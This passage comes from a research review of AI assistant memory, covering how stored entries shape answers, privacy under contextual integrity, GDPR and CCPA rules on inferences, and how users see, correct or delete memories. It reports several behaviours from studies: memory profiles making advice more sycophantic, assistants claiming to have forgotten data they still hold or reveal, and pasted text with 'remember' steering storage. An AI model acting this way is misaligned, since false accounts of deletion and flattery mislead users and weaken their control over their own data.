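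Experiments support parts of this loop. Those above show that entries affect answers, and Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) show in *The Personalization Mirage* that answers can contain new claims about the user. They gave 12 models three facts about an invented person and set tasks such as choosing a gift or describing the person's flat. Depending on the model, 35 to 49 per cent of the claims about the person were stereotypes or inventions. The tasks encouraged this, because three facts about a person are not enough to describe their flat. But if a memory system extracts facts from the assistant's replies, it could store some of these claims.

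Sun and colleagues also had the models update a profile over eight rounds of conversation. GPT-5.5's profiles grew from an average of 18.5 inferred attributes to 125. The model kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the person described visiting a big city for the first time. No model withdrew an inference in any of the tests because a later remark contradicted it. However, this pilot had only two invented people, and the models had instructions to retain earlier attributes.

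The closest test of the loop comes from AI agents that carry out tasks. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes "error reproduction", in which an agent follows a faulty rule, records what it did, and derives the same rule from the record. Deleting the original rule doesn't remove later copies. The paper reports associations between earlier and later rules that are consistent with error reproduction.

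They also built a system that keeps the records but discards its rules after each task. On one set of household tasks, an agent using the Qwen3-Coder-Next model succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time with this system, compared with 84.7 per cent when it stored rules. But an agent that kept records and never wrote rules succeeded 84.4 per cent of the time. Much of the gain on those tasks therefore seems to come from how the new system uses its records, rather than from discarding the rules.

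None of these studies tracks an entry through the whole loop in a chat assistant with real users. The least tested step is the one in which a user's silence counts as agreement. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) argues that persistent memory could extend such feedback from one session to the next, which is plausible but still a conjecture.

### Does memory improve answers?

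Memory helps when a question depends on something the user said before. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what to buy for automatic flash exposure with "my underwater photography setup". Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general checklist and leaves the user to work out what is compatible. With memory, it names a trigger that fits the user's camera housing and one of their flashes, and warns that probably no single trigger works with both flashes. Bensal and colleagues found that on moral questions models had got wrong, memories of a user's correct views led them to the right answer between 72 and 87 per cent of the time.

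Real users are less consistently pleased with answers that use memories. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a study in which 87 people compared answers to their own past ChatGPT questions, one written with memories about them and one without. When the instructions told the model to use memories where appropriate, people preferred the answer with memory 38.7 per cent of the time and the one without it 41.9 per cent. When the instructions encouraged the model to use memories whenever possible, the figures were 34.6 and 49.3 per cent.

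Whether users preferred answers with memory depended heavily on the model. Under the ordinary instructions, users tended to prefer answers with memory from Claude Opus 5 (48.1 to 36.5 per cent) and GPT-5.2. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, they preferred answers without memory (59.5 to 30.7 per cent). Participants had been able to edit their memory profiles, so badly chosen entries probably don't fully explain the results.

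The study probably understates the value of memory, because it excluded questions that depended on earlier conversations. The question about the underwater camera might have been left out. But tests that use a language model as judge may overstate memory's value. In comparisons where users had a clear preference, an automated judge chose the answer with memory 67.2 per cent of the time, while the users chose it 45.0 per cent.

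Memory profiles can also make an assistant more flattering. Jain, Park and colleagues (*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 2025) collected two weeks of chats from 38 people and had five models give personal advice with and without information from those chats. Adding a memory profile was associated with a 45 per cent increase in overly agreeable advice for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4, but no significant change for GPT-5.1. Some people may like such advice, so user preference alone isn't enough to judge whether memory helps.

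### Could better use replace strict storage?

A store full of irrelevant facts would do little harm to a model's answers if the model always used memories only when they were relevant. Some methods for choosing among memories at answer time look promising. Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026) report in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* that having a model reason about whether a memory fits the user's intention resolved 80 per cent of the bad cases they had observed in a commercial assistant. A simpler change is to group the same memories by subject. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* that this reduced leakage on PersistBench by an average of 8.8 per cent across seven models, without making the memories less useful.

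Stricter filtering also removes helpful memories. When Pulipaka and colleagues passed on only memories that closely resembled the question, leakage failures fell from 50 per cent to zero and sycophancy failures from 88 to 14 per cent, but failures to use helpful memories rose from 20 to 97 per cent. Using a language model as the filter raised failures on helpful memories only from 19 to 27 per cent, but it left leakage failures at 31 per cent and hardly affected sycophancy.

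Bensal and colleagues compared correcting for bad memories when the model answers with changing what the system stores. On the moral questions, models using Mem0 memories switched to the user's wrong view 41.0 per cent of the time. Warning the model that memories might be mistaken reduced this to 26.5 per cent. Replacing the extracted memories with a summary that kept both sides of the conversation reduced it to 12.8 per cent and slightly improved accuracy on a recall test. The researchers expect such summaries to work less well as histories grow, because their method had no way to reconcile new summaries with old ones.

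For the vegetarian whose father loves steak, the natural remedy is to improve how the assistant uses memories when it answers, since no storage rule should reject "User is vegetarian". This helps much less when the memory is false. HaluMem found that extraction errors carry through to later answers. Even a perfect relevance filter would select the false entry "User cannot eat gluten" when the user asks for a bread recipe.

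## Sensitive details, other people and the law

An assistant sometimes should not keep a memory even if it is true, will last for years and would improve later answers. Suppose a user types, "I've just found out I have type 2 diabetes. What can I cook this week?" The note "User has type 2 diabetes" passes four of the five tests. It is about the user, the user asserted it, it will probably stay true for years, and it is relevant to every later question about food. It is less clear whether the note passes the fifth test, which is whether the user expects the assistant to keep it. They may welcome the note the next time they want a recipe but strongly object if the assistant mentions their diabetes in a job application.

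### Contextual integrity

In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum (2004) proposed a theory that accounts for both reactions. In her theory, the setting in which someone shares information has norms about what is appropriate to reveal there and where the information may go afterwards. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains that in a medical setting it is appropriate to discuss one's physical condition but not one's salary.

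*Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) sets out five parameters that a complete privacy norm must specify. The least familiar is the transmission principle, the condition under which information passes from one party to another, such as consent or confidentiality.

| Parameter | Asking for recipes | Applying for a job |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The user | The user |
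| Sender | The user | The assistant, writing for the user |
| Recipient | The assistant | An employer |
| Type of information | A diagnosis | A diagnosis |
| Transmission principle | In return for help with cooking | The user never agreed to tell the employer |

The diagnosis is the same in both columns, but the sender, the recipient and the condition under which it is shared have changed. If the user asked the assistant to write to a dietitian, the letter could mention diabetes without violating privacy under this theory, which doesn't treat privacy as secrecy.

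Contextual integrity is easier to apply to the job application than to the note. If the assistant uses the note only for later recipes, nobody new learns about the diagnosis, and the company already has it in the chat log. However, the user shared the diagnosis to get this week's dinners, and the note keeps it available indefinitely. Nissenbaum argues that ten people who each see your shopping once are different from one party that records and stores it. She also increasingly favours a sixth parameter, for how the recipient uses the information. Assistant memory is a good reason to add one, since an assistant could use the same note to suggest recipes or to steer the user away from a physically demanding job.

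Under the theory, norms are also judged by whether they serve the purpose of the setting. Patients who fear that their doctor will pass on what they say may lie or stay away, which defeats the purpose of medicine. Similarly, someone who finds that an assistant has mentioned their diabetes in a job application may stop telling it about their health, and then get recipes that suit them less well.

The theory starts from settled norms, but people have hardly had time to settle any for chat assistants, which they may use for recipes, medical advice and scheduling in the same afternoon. Nissenbaum accepts that many new practices have no good precedent and suggests judging them directly by the interests, values and purposes at stake. This helps to organise the argument about the diabetes note, but reasonable people could still disagree about the answer.

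Assistants can also infer facts that the user never shared in any setting. Nissenbaum says companies commonly assume that the rules for the original data also cover whatever they infer from it. A well-known counterexample is the American retailer Target, which worked out from purchases which customers were pregnant. Nissenbaum argues that the stricter norms for pregnancy should instead apply to the purchases that reveal it, such as toiletries and vitamins. By the same reasoning, replacing "User has type 2 diabetes" with "User wants low-sugar recipes" makes the stored memory less revealing, but the new note still deserves some of the care due to a diagnosis.

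### Testing what models reveal

Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) used the theory in *CIMemories* to test how models handle a large memory store. They invented ten people with an average of 147 stored facts each, about subjects such as money, health, legal trouble and relationships. They then asked models to write messages on each person's behalf to recipients such as landlords and loan officers.

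For each task, GPT-5 labelled the facts as necessary or inappropriate to share, ten times in each of three roles: someone protective of their privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. The researchers used only the labels that were the same in every attempt, so the benchmark covers fairly clear cases.

Each model received the person's whole memory store and wrote every message five times. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, checked which facts the messages stated outright. The middle column of the table gives the share of facts that a model revealed at least once in a context where they were inappropriate. The last column gives the average share of necessary facts that the model included.

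| Model | Inappropriate facts revealed (%) | Necessary facts included (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8 | 44.0 |
| GPT-5 | 25.1 | 56.6 |
| o3 | 38.5 | 55.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.4 | 54.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4 | 59.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4 | 52.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9 | 46.6 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1 | 57.6 |

GPT-4o revealed the fewest inappropriate facts but also left out the largest number of necessary ones. However, a model can reveal fewer inappropriate facts without leaving out many more necessary ones. GPT-5 included almost as many necessary facts as Qwen-3 32B and revealed about a third as many inappropriate ones.

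Sometimes the model revealed facts unrelated to the message's purpose. A message to a landlord about a lease disclosed that the state nursing board had suspended the user's licence. Another, meant to explain symptoms to an emergency room, mentioned a withheld bonus of $3,500. More often, the model chose the right subject but gave too much detail. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 81.7 per cent of the necessary financial facts but also revealed 14.3 per cent of the unnecessary ones.

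In one message to a human resources department, the model revealed the case number of the user's divorce. It could not have done so if the system had stored only "User is getting divorced".

The percentages are high partly because one lapse is enough to count against a fact. If a model reveals a fact with probability *p* each time it could, the chance that it does so at least once in *n* answers is

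1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In CIMemories, the average fact is inappropriate to reveal in about 26 tasks. The model answers each task five times, so it has about 130 chances to reveal the fact. If those chances were equal and independent, a one in 450 probability of revealing it each time would be enough to reach GPT-5's 25 per cent. When GPT-5 answered each task only once, its rate rose from 0.1 per cent after one task to 9.6 per cent after 40. A model can therefore avoid inappropriate disclosures in nearly every message and still reveal a good deal about someone who uses it for years.

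CIMemories tests how models use memories rather than how they decide what to store, but one of its experiments is relevant to that decision. For five of the invented people, Mireshghallah and colleagues kept the number of necessary facts constant and gradually added ones that were inappropriate to share. GPT-5 revealed more and more of the added facts, and its messages became no more complete. Storing a sensitive fact therefore increases the risk in every task that doesn't need it, and its benefit in the tasks that do need it has to outweigh that risk.

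When told to include the absolute minimum, GPT-5 revealed fewer inappropriate facts but also left out more of the necessary ones. Reasoning before answering worked better in a comparison of two Qwen models, reducing inappropriate disclosures with almost no loss of necessary facts. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) uses CIMemories to show that training a model further for helpfulness may lead it to reveal private details from memory unprompted, such as an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

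The CIMemories benchmark has weaknesses. All the people in it are invented, and the models tested are from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5 supplied the labels and was also one of the models tested, which may have given it an advantage. Hannoon and colleagues chose not to use CIMemories for their main experiments because many of its memories make sense only when read together and much of the released data lacks labels.

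### What 766 people's stores contained

The people in CIMemories have unusually eventful lives, so their stores contain far more sensitive facts than most. The largest count from real stores is in Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* (2026), which analysed 12,112 ChatGPT memory entries from 766 users. The entries came from more than 1,200 donated chat histories, and GPT-5 labelled the contents of each entry.

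About 65 per cent of the entries recorded nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a way of working. The table shows some of the more personal details, and an entry can count in more than one row.

| Content | Entries | Share of all entries |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 1,770 | 14.6% |
| Identifying details about somebody else | 703 | 5.8% |
| Occupations and employers | 700 | 5.8% |
| Locations | 509 | 4.2% |
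| Family details | 452 | 3.7% |
| Highly sensitive material | 84 | 0.7% |

The last category includes passwords, medical records, addiction, trauma and financial distress, but leaves out many ordinary remarks about health or religion. That may explain why the figure is so much lower than the 7 per cent of special-category data that Dash and colleagues found. The 84 entries were spread across 46 people, so about 6 per cent of users had at least one.

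Two entries contained working credentials. A student had asked for help with database homework, and ChatGPT stored the username and password for the database. It also stored a token that anyone could use to access another user's analytics account. The password was about the student, explicitly stated and possibly useful next time, so a rule based only on whether facts are lasting and useful might well keep it. Twenty-three entries were medical records, and those that Garimella checked were very specific; one listed six drugs, most with their doses.

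Users had rarely asked for any of this. Garimella found signs of an explicit request behind only 0.6 per cent of entries.

Entries that look harmless separately can identify someone when combined. Garimella gives the example of a user who comes from Berlin, works as a senior data engineer at SAP and has a wife called Maria who is expecting their second child. Suppose, to use invented numbers, a city has a million adults and one in 2,000 has a particular job at a particular firm, which leaves 500 people. If one in 100 of them has a wife called Maria, 5 remain. If one in 50 of those is expecting a second child, the expected number of matches falls to 0.1, so anyone who fits all three descriptions is probably the only one.

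Among the 577 users with at least three entries, GPT-5 rated 83 per cent at medium risk of re-identification and 2.3 per cent, or 13 people, at high risk. These are a model's estimates, and nobody tried to identify the people. The risk matters more if somebody other than OpenAI obtains the store, since OpenAI usually knows who holds an account already. An admission rule that judges each candidate separately can't prevent re-identification, because Berlin, SAP and Maria would each pass. The rule would have to take into account what the new entry adds to the rest of the store.

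The analysis took a few hours with AI coding agents and cost less than $10. Garimella calls it a first pass and warns that the results may not be fully correct. The credentials and drug lists are solid evidence because Garimella quotes the entries themselves, with the secrets removed. The percentages depend on GPT-5's labels, so they are less certain.

### What companies say about sensitive details

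OpenAI used to promise more restraint in remembering sensitive information than it does now. According to Dash and colleagues, its earlier documentation said it had trained ChatGPT not to remember such information unless the user explicitly asked. The medical records in Garimella's data suggest that this training often failed, although a few users may have asked ChatGPT to remember them.

OpenAI now tells users that "Sensitive information can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT." It advises them to review their memory settings and sources, and to use a non-personalised temporary chat for anything they don't want remembered. OpenAI may still instruct the model to avoid some subjects, but its current help page on memory contains no commitment to do so. More of the responsibility therefore falls on users, who have to anticipate which remarks the system might keep. The warning also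 doesn't cover what the system infers about users, which they can hardly withhold.

According to the same page, ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as dietary preferences, to write better web searches. This can help a user find a restaurant. But if the search goes to an outside company, a dietary preference that came from a diagnosis has reached a new recipient, which is the kind of change that contextual integrity is meant to identify.

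Anthropic makes a firmer promise, since Claude leaves sensitive topics out of its memory by default. But a user who turns them on so that Claude will remember a gluten allergy also allows it to remember the other sensitive topics.

Both approaches sort information by subject. Nissenbaum objects to accounts of privacy that depend on a single factor such as sensitivity, and a list of subjects can miss cases like the earlier remark about being adopted. But a list is easier to explain and check than a rule based on what the user expects, which would require the model to judge each case. A list seems a reasonable minimum as long as developers don't treat everything outside it as safe.

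### The law on a false inference

Suppose someone with a new baby spends several weeks asking for meals they can eat with one hand. They mention that they aren't sleeping and have stopped seeing friends. Background synthesis adds "User may be depressed" to the memory store, although the user is exhausted, not depressed.

In Europe, the GDPR covers any information about an identifiable person, including a company's guesses about them. California has a comparable law, the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). Four of the GDPR's rules matter most for an assistant's memory.

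| Rule | What it requires | "User may be depressed" |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 5(1)(c), minimisation | Data must be relevant and limited to what the purpose requires | Recipes don't require it |
| GDPR Article 5(1)(d), accuracy | The company must take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data | It is false, though "may be" gives the company an argument |
| GDPR Article 16, rectification | People can have inaccurate data about them corrected | The user can demand a correction, once they know about the entry |
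| GDPR Article 9, special categories | The company may not process health and certain other data unless an exception applies | It concerns mental health, so the company needs an exception |
| CCPA | Inferences used to build a profile count as personal information, and people can request corrections | It is an inference about the user's state of mind |

The data minimisation rule excludes less when a company describes its purpose vaguely. If the purpose is to suggest recipes, a note about a user's mood is plainly unnecessary. But a company that says its purpose is to personalise every conversation could argue that it needs the note to choose a suitable tone.

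Because the note says "may", the company could argue that it meets the accuracy rule, since it only records a possibility and that possibility was real given what the user had typed. That argument gets weaker if the assistant acts on the note as though it were a diagnosis, because under the GDPR accuracy depends on what the company uses the data for. Kwon's experiments also suggest that a later rewrite of the note could easily drop the "may".

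Correcting the entry may not give the user what they want either, in which case deleting it would serve them better. "User is not depressed" would be accurate, but it would still be a note about their mental health, and it might prompt the assistant to raise the subject.

The special-category rule is the strictest, and the EU's Court of Justice has interpreted it broadly. Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law that required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests. An ethics commission published some of this information online, including the name of the person's spouse or partner. A name is not itself special-category data, but readers could often deduce the person's sexual orientation from it. The court held that publishing data that could indirectly disclose sexual orientation counts as processing special-category data. In a 2023 case involving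 Meta, it added that the prohibition applies whether or not the information revealed is correct.

Under these rulings, "User may be depressed" is almost certainly special-category data, even though the system inferred it and got it wrong. The exception most likely to apply is explicit consent. A user who says "Remember that I have diabetes" has arguably given it, but nobody asked for the note about depression. A memory setting that is on by default is unlikely to be enough, because explicit consent requires the user to state their agreement.

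Taken to its limit, the broad reading of the ruling could make a large share of any memory store special-category data, and the rules would then be hard for companies to follow and for regulators to enforce. If a store holds the seemingly safe note "User has a husband", taken from a question about a birthday present, and also shows that the user is a man, the two entries reveal his sexual orientation, much as the Lithuanian declarations did. A halal recipe may reveal a religion. A court might judge the seriousness of the interference differently for a private note than for the Lithuanian declarations, which were published to the whole world, but the legal definition of special-category data doesn't depend on publication.

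California law deals with inferences more directly. It covers those a business draws to create a profile of someone's characteristics, including "psychological trends" and "predispositions". Loomba and Leong explain that the law can therefore regulate what a system concludes about a user as much as what the user said. A company would struggle to argue that one note in a memory store is not a profile, since the store's purpose is to describe the user. However, the right to correct requires only commercially reasonable efforts, and the law applies only to businesses above a certain size or with a large trade in personal data.

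### Changes to European law in 2026

The EU may soon change some of these rules. In October 2026, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* announced the member states' position on the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the Council will now negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission. A 17 November entry on *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page of the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR changes as plans.

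White reports that the Council wants to keep the current definition of personal data, so false inferences would still be covered. Two other proposals could affect AI memory.

The first concerns the legal basis for using personal data in AI. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* says the Commission's proposal confirms that companies can rely on their "legitimate interests" when they develop and operate AI systems. Under current law, a company that does so must weigh its interests against the rights of the people concerned. The campaign group noyb opposes the change and reads the Council's version as deciding in advance that the company's interests prevail. noyb's *AI* (2026) adds that the provision would cover people who have never been customers of an AI company. If noyb is right, people mentioned in someone else's chats would be in a weaker position than they are now.

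The second proposal is an exception for special-category data. According to a note from the Council of the EU, the Commission's version would apply only when a company doesn't aim to process such data but some remains anyway, and it would require safeguards. This would suit a model developer whose training data contains stray medical details. It fits "User may be depressed" badly, because the system produced that information itself and saved it. A Council draft from May 2026 was narrower still. It specified that, in AI development, the exception should not cover data collected through prompts, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. If that limit survives the negotiations, companies will struggle to use the exception for what people type to an assistant.

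### People the user mentions

In Garimella's data, the 703 entries about other people came from 205 users, more than a quarter of all users. They included children's names and ages, spouses' employers, doctors' recommendations and the behaviour of former partners. None of these people took part in the conversations, and few are likely to know that the entries exist.

Useful advice often depends on users talking about their relatives. Most families would not consider it a breach of confidence for a user to ask how to support a sister with coeliac disease. The sister probably expects her sibling to mention her diet to a cook or a friend, but she may not expect a company to keep a note of it, possibly for years after the conversation. She also had no say in the terms on which the company keeps it.

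At least in law, people whom a user mentions have more rights than Garimella implies by writing that they cannot request deletion. The GDPR protects anyone whom the data identifies, and the CCPA protects any California resident whom it identifies, whether or not they have an account. The GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal activities, so a user does nothing unlawful by mentioning their sister, but that exemption doesn't cover the company running the service. A company that obtains someone's data from another person must normally inform the person the data is about, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

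The sister would find these rights much harder to use. First she would have to suspect that the entry exists. The company is unlikely to tell her, since it has no contact details for her and a message would reveal that her sibling had been discussing her health. If she wrote to the company, a search for her name might find nothing, because the entry reads only "User's sister cannot eat gluten". The GDPR lets her supply extra information to help the company find it, such as her sibling's name and email address. But the company would then have to confirm that she is the right sister and avoid disclosing anything private about the account holder. Asking her sibling to delete the entry would be far simpler.

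That works only when the two are on good terms. Someone who wants to know what a former partner has told an assistant may have no safe way to ask. But a user may also be keeping a record of a former partner's threats, and deleting that record at the former partner's request would harm the person who most needs it. A rule that always favoured either the user or the person mentioned would therefore be unfair.

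In OpenAI's workspaces for healthcare organisations, the newer version of memory is off by default and falls outside the contract that covers patient data under American law. OpenAI tells staff not to enter patient data when they use the feature. This protects patients, whom a doctor might otherwise mention in the way other users mention their relatives. Ordinary accounts have no equivalent instruction about other people.

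The Lithuanian case suggests a partial remedy for systems to use when writing the note. The court thought that the declarations could refer to "a spouse, cohabitee or partner" without giving the name, because the name wasn't necessary to reveal a conflict of interest. A memory system could similarly store "User's sister cannot eat gluten" and leave out her name, age, employer and doctor's name. The note would be just as useful for planning Sunday dinner, and anyone who obtained the store would learn less about her. People who know the family could still identify her, particularly if the user has only one sister.

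## Whether users can see, correct and delete what was stored

Developers can defend an assistant that stores too much by arguing that the user can delete a mistaken entry, such as "User cannot eat gluten", whereas a fact the assistant never stored can't help anyone. OpenAI often gives this kind of reassurance. The Columbia Journalism Review counted the phrase "You're in control" five times in the company's documentation about memory.

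The defence needs three premises: users can see the entries, they look at them, and their corrections work. If all three hold, a wrong entry costs less, and the system can afford to store notes it is less sure of. The earlier threshold for storing a note was *C* / (*B* + *C*), with *B* the benefit of a right note and *C* the cost of a wrong one. Let *k* be the share of wrong entries that users fix before they do harm. The threshold then falls to

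(1 − *k*)*C* / (*B* + (1 − *k*)*C*).

For the guess about a user's health, with *B* at 1 and *C* at 9, the threshold was 0.9. If users fix nine in ten wrong entries, the threshold drops to 0.47, and the system could store guesses that are slightly more likely to be wrong than right. If users fix only one in ten, the threshold drops only to 0.89.

### What users can see

ChatGPT's current memory page shows a high-level summary, which OpenAI says may omit details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or drawn from sources that ChatGPT does not display individually. OpenAI doesn't explain what makes a detail unsuitable. If sensitive guesses about the user count as unsuitable, the summary leaves out some of the entries that users would most want to check. A list below an answer may also show which chats, files or emails contributed to it, but this list can be incomplete too.

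The older saved list showed each entry on its own line. Zaman and Hoque report that by September 2026 the summary had replaced it as the default, so users see specific entries only if they change the setting. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that users can quickly spot and delete a wrong fact they stated, but that wrong assumptions made by the system are the hardest errors to see.

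*FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) measured how much is missing from the lists of memories that users can see. The researchers invented two people, each with 83 personal attributes, such as a blood type, a job and a history of drug use. They chose unusual values so that a model was unlikely to guess them. In June and July 2026, they had these people chat with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika, a companion app, on free accounts. The chats covered ordinary tasks such as writing emails and planning a budget, and included no requests to remember anything.

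The researchers then deleted the chat history, kept the saved memory, and looked for the attributes in three ways. They read the visible list, asked the assistant what it remembered about the user, and asked about each attribute by name. The table gives the percentage of the 83 attributes that each method found. The last column counts an attribute if at least one method found it.

| Assistant | Visible list | General question | Specific questions | Any method |
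|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8 | 31.3 | 71.1 | 80.7 |
| Replika | 38.6 | 42.2 | 48.2 | 59.0 |
| Copilot | 0.0 | 18.1 | 34.9 | 39.8 |
| Gemini | 0.0 | 16.9 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| Claude | 25.3 | 6.0 | 25.3 | 31.3 |

On average, specific questions revealed about 21 percentage points more than the visible list did. ChatGPT's list showed only about half of the attributes it had evidently kept. Claude kept the fewest attributes, though these included all the financial ones. Its list showed as many attributes as the specific questions revealed.

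OpenAI suggests that users can also check by asking ChatGPT what it remembers. In this test, asking revealed less than the list did, and much less with Claude. A user who relied on the assistant's answer would have missed most of what it had stored.

The size of the gap depends partly on how the researchers counted. ChatGPT disclosed the attribute in only 35.0 per cent of its answers to the specific questions, so the 71.1 per cent must include many attributes that it disclosed in some attempts but not others. Some answers may also have drawn on chats that the company had not finished deleting, rather than on a hidden memory store. In either case, the user had no list that showed these attributes.

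Some of these products have since changed. Gemini users can now see and edit what Gemini remembers, and Anthropic gave Claude users editable topics in August 2026. The researchers deleted ChatGPT's memories through its saved-memories page, so their results probably describe ChatGPT's older memory system.

### Do users look?

Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States, most of them experienced with technology, for *When Disability Disclosure Travels*. One participant periodically asks each assistant what it knows, finds the answer "90% right", and corrects the rest, sometimes because a fact was about somebody else. The defence that users can correct what is stored relies on this habit. But another participant said, "I don't really notice when AI does save stuff to memory", and a third participant learned during the interview that assistants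 keep memories.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues interviewed 18 people in China for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025). Several thought an assistant remembers things only within one chat, which would give them no reason to open a memory page. Chen, Molina and colleagues interviewed 20 ChatGPT users for *AI Never Forgets* (2026). Most were unpleasantly surprised to learn what it had remembered about them, so they probably had not been reading their entries.

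In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave 15 participants a chat assistant with a conventional memory page. They had participants send a message containing private information, asked them to assume they didn't want it kept, then watched what they did. Three found the memory page, seven asked the assistant to forget, and two deleted the conversation. All 15 participants had previously wanted an assistant to forget something, so they were probably more motivated than most users. But the assistant was an unfamiliar prototype, and the session lasted only an hour.

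These studies are small, and none shows how many users of a real product open its memory page, though the companies could easily count them.

Users who never check what was stored can still catch a mistake if it produces an odd answer, but they are less likely to notice missing information. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) describes a test in which a user makes a passing remark suggesting that numbers or forms make them anxious, and the assistant writes its own notes. Five models recorded this in 78 to 100 per cent of cases. One of them, DeepSeek, later left out necessary information 8 percentage points more often than after the same chat without the remark. The effect was smaller or unclear for the other four. If a model leaves out a fee or a deadline to avoid making a user anxious, the user may see nothing wrong with the answer.

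### Do corrections work?

ChatGPT users can correct a memory by highlighting part of the memory summary and typing a correction. They can also select "Don't mention this again", which reduces future references to the information but does not delete its source. Deleting a saved memory does not delete the chat it came from, and the memory can remain if the user deletes only the chat.

Suppose the user who mentioned being adopted wants every trace of it gone. Under OpenAI's instructions, they may have to remove it from the summary and the saved memories, delete every chat that refers to it (including archived chats) and every file that contains it, and disconnect any app where it appears. Switching memory off doesn't delete the chats, and if the user switches it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from them.

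Many people would ask the assistant to forget, as nearly half of Xu and colleagues' participants did. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, found that current models fail to delete information on request, even when they claim to have forgotten it. Removing only the messages that match the request leaves later messages that depend on them. For example, if a user mentions an adoption and the assistant drafts a letter about it to the user's children, the letter remains after the user's message is deleted. Ohrimenko's remedy is to record which messages depend on which, so that the system can find and remove the later ones too.

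One participant in Xu and colleagues' study asked the assistant to forget a phone number, got a confirmation, and then asked for the number. The assistant claimed not to remember it, but the number was still visible further up the chat, and the participant said, "I don't believe it."

Jarin and colleagues tested deletion more systematically. They deleted both the chats and the saved memories, waited 48 hours, and asked about each attribute again. The table gives the percentage of answers that revealed the attribute's correct value.

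| Assistant | Chats deleted, memories kept | Both deleted |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35.0 | 26.7 |
| Copilot | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Replika | About 26 | 13.4 |
| Claude | 10.1 | 0.6 |
| Gemini | 10.3 | 0.0 |

ChatGPT still revealed an estrangement from the user's parents, a bowel disease and drug use. Gemini revealed nothing in answer to these questions, but revealed the attribute in 2.9 per cent of answers to more manipulative prompts.

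Slow deletion may explain part of this. OpenAI warns that deletions can take time to propagate, and it allows itself up to 30 days to delete what ChatGPT has learned from past chats after a user turns that feature off. Gemini's results also suggest that time matters. Its option to delete all memories was unavailable, so the researchers could only repeat the steps they had used to delete its chats, but disclosures still fell from 10.3 per cent to zero. Testing the accounts again after a month would have shown whether ChatGPT's memories were slow to disappear or permanent.

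The study used only two invented people, which is a more serious limitation because a fault in one account can greatly change a result. After deletion, Copilot disclosed attributes in 23.8 per cent of answers on the accounts with ordinary chats, but in only 1.9 per cent on accounts where the same two people had pasted in documents. A deletion control that worked consistently should not produce such different figures. The results are good evidence that deletion can fail, or at least take more than two days, but they don't show how often it fails for real users. It would also have helped to put the same questions to new accounts that had never received the facts, since a model can guess some attributes, such as gender.

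Correcting or deleting a memory can also come too late, because it does not retract what the assistant has already sent. In a separate test, Jarin and colleagues let Gemini send emails and used prompts meant to draw out stored facts. Gemini disclosed the attribute to an outside recipient in 31.9 per cent of attempts.

These figures allow a rough estimate of *k*, the share of wrong entries that users fix in time. If half the entries are visible, as with ChatGPT's list, and one user in five finds the page, as in Xu and colleagues' study, then *k* is at most about 0.1, even if everyone who finds the page successfully corrects every mistake they can see. The true figure could be much higher, because the two numbers come from different products and very few people, and users also correct some mistakes in conversation. But it would have to be several times higher to justify loose storage of guesses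 about health.

### The word "remember" in pasted text

Jarin and colleagues also tested what happens when a user pastes in an email or note containing words such as "remember" and asks for a summary or rewrite, without asking the assistant to store anything. Copilot stored 65.1 per cent of the attributes in these tests, compared with 39.8 per cent in ordinary chats. The share rose by 16 percentage points for Claude, 11 for Gemini and 4 for ChatGPT, and fell by about 12 for Replika. The pasted text also presented the facts in one block instead of spreading them over a long chat, so words such as "remember" may not account for all of the change.

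Claude stored none of the identifying details, such as phone numbers and legal names, from ordinary chats, but half of those from the pasted text. A rule that makes an exception for explicit requests therefore depends on how well the system recognises who is making the request. If a user pastes in a landlord's email that ends "Remember my new number", the landlord is addressing the tenant. A system could treat pasted text as a document and accept requests to remember only from what the user types around it. This would fail when users paste in their own notes and want them kept, but they could say so in a few words.

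### What people want an assistant to forget

Before their laboratory study, Xu and colleagues asked 146 people about times when they had wanted an assistant to forget something, and sorted the 179 incidents they collected into 15 categories. Several, such as health and religion, appear on the usual legal lists of sensitive information, but others do not, including low opinions of oneself, conflicts with friends or colleagues, and loneliness or shame. Professional details were sensitive only in some circumstances. A user might be happy for the assistant to remember that they work in technology, but not that they are looking for another job while still employed.

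Many of the people who wanted something forgotten had needed to share it to get help. Others had typed more than they intended because they were upset, drunk or short of sleep, so advice to think before typing would have helped them little. The researchers recruited only people who had wanted something forgotten, so the incidents show the range of such wishes but not how common they are.

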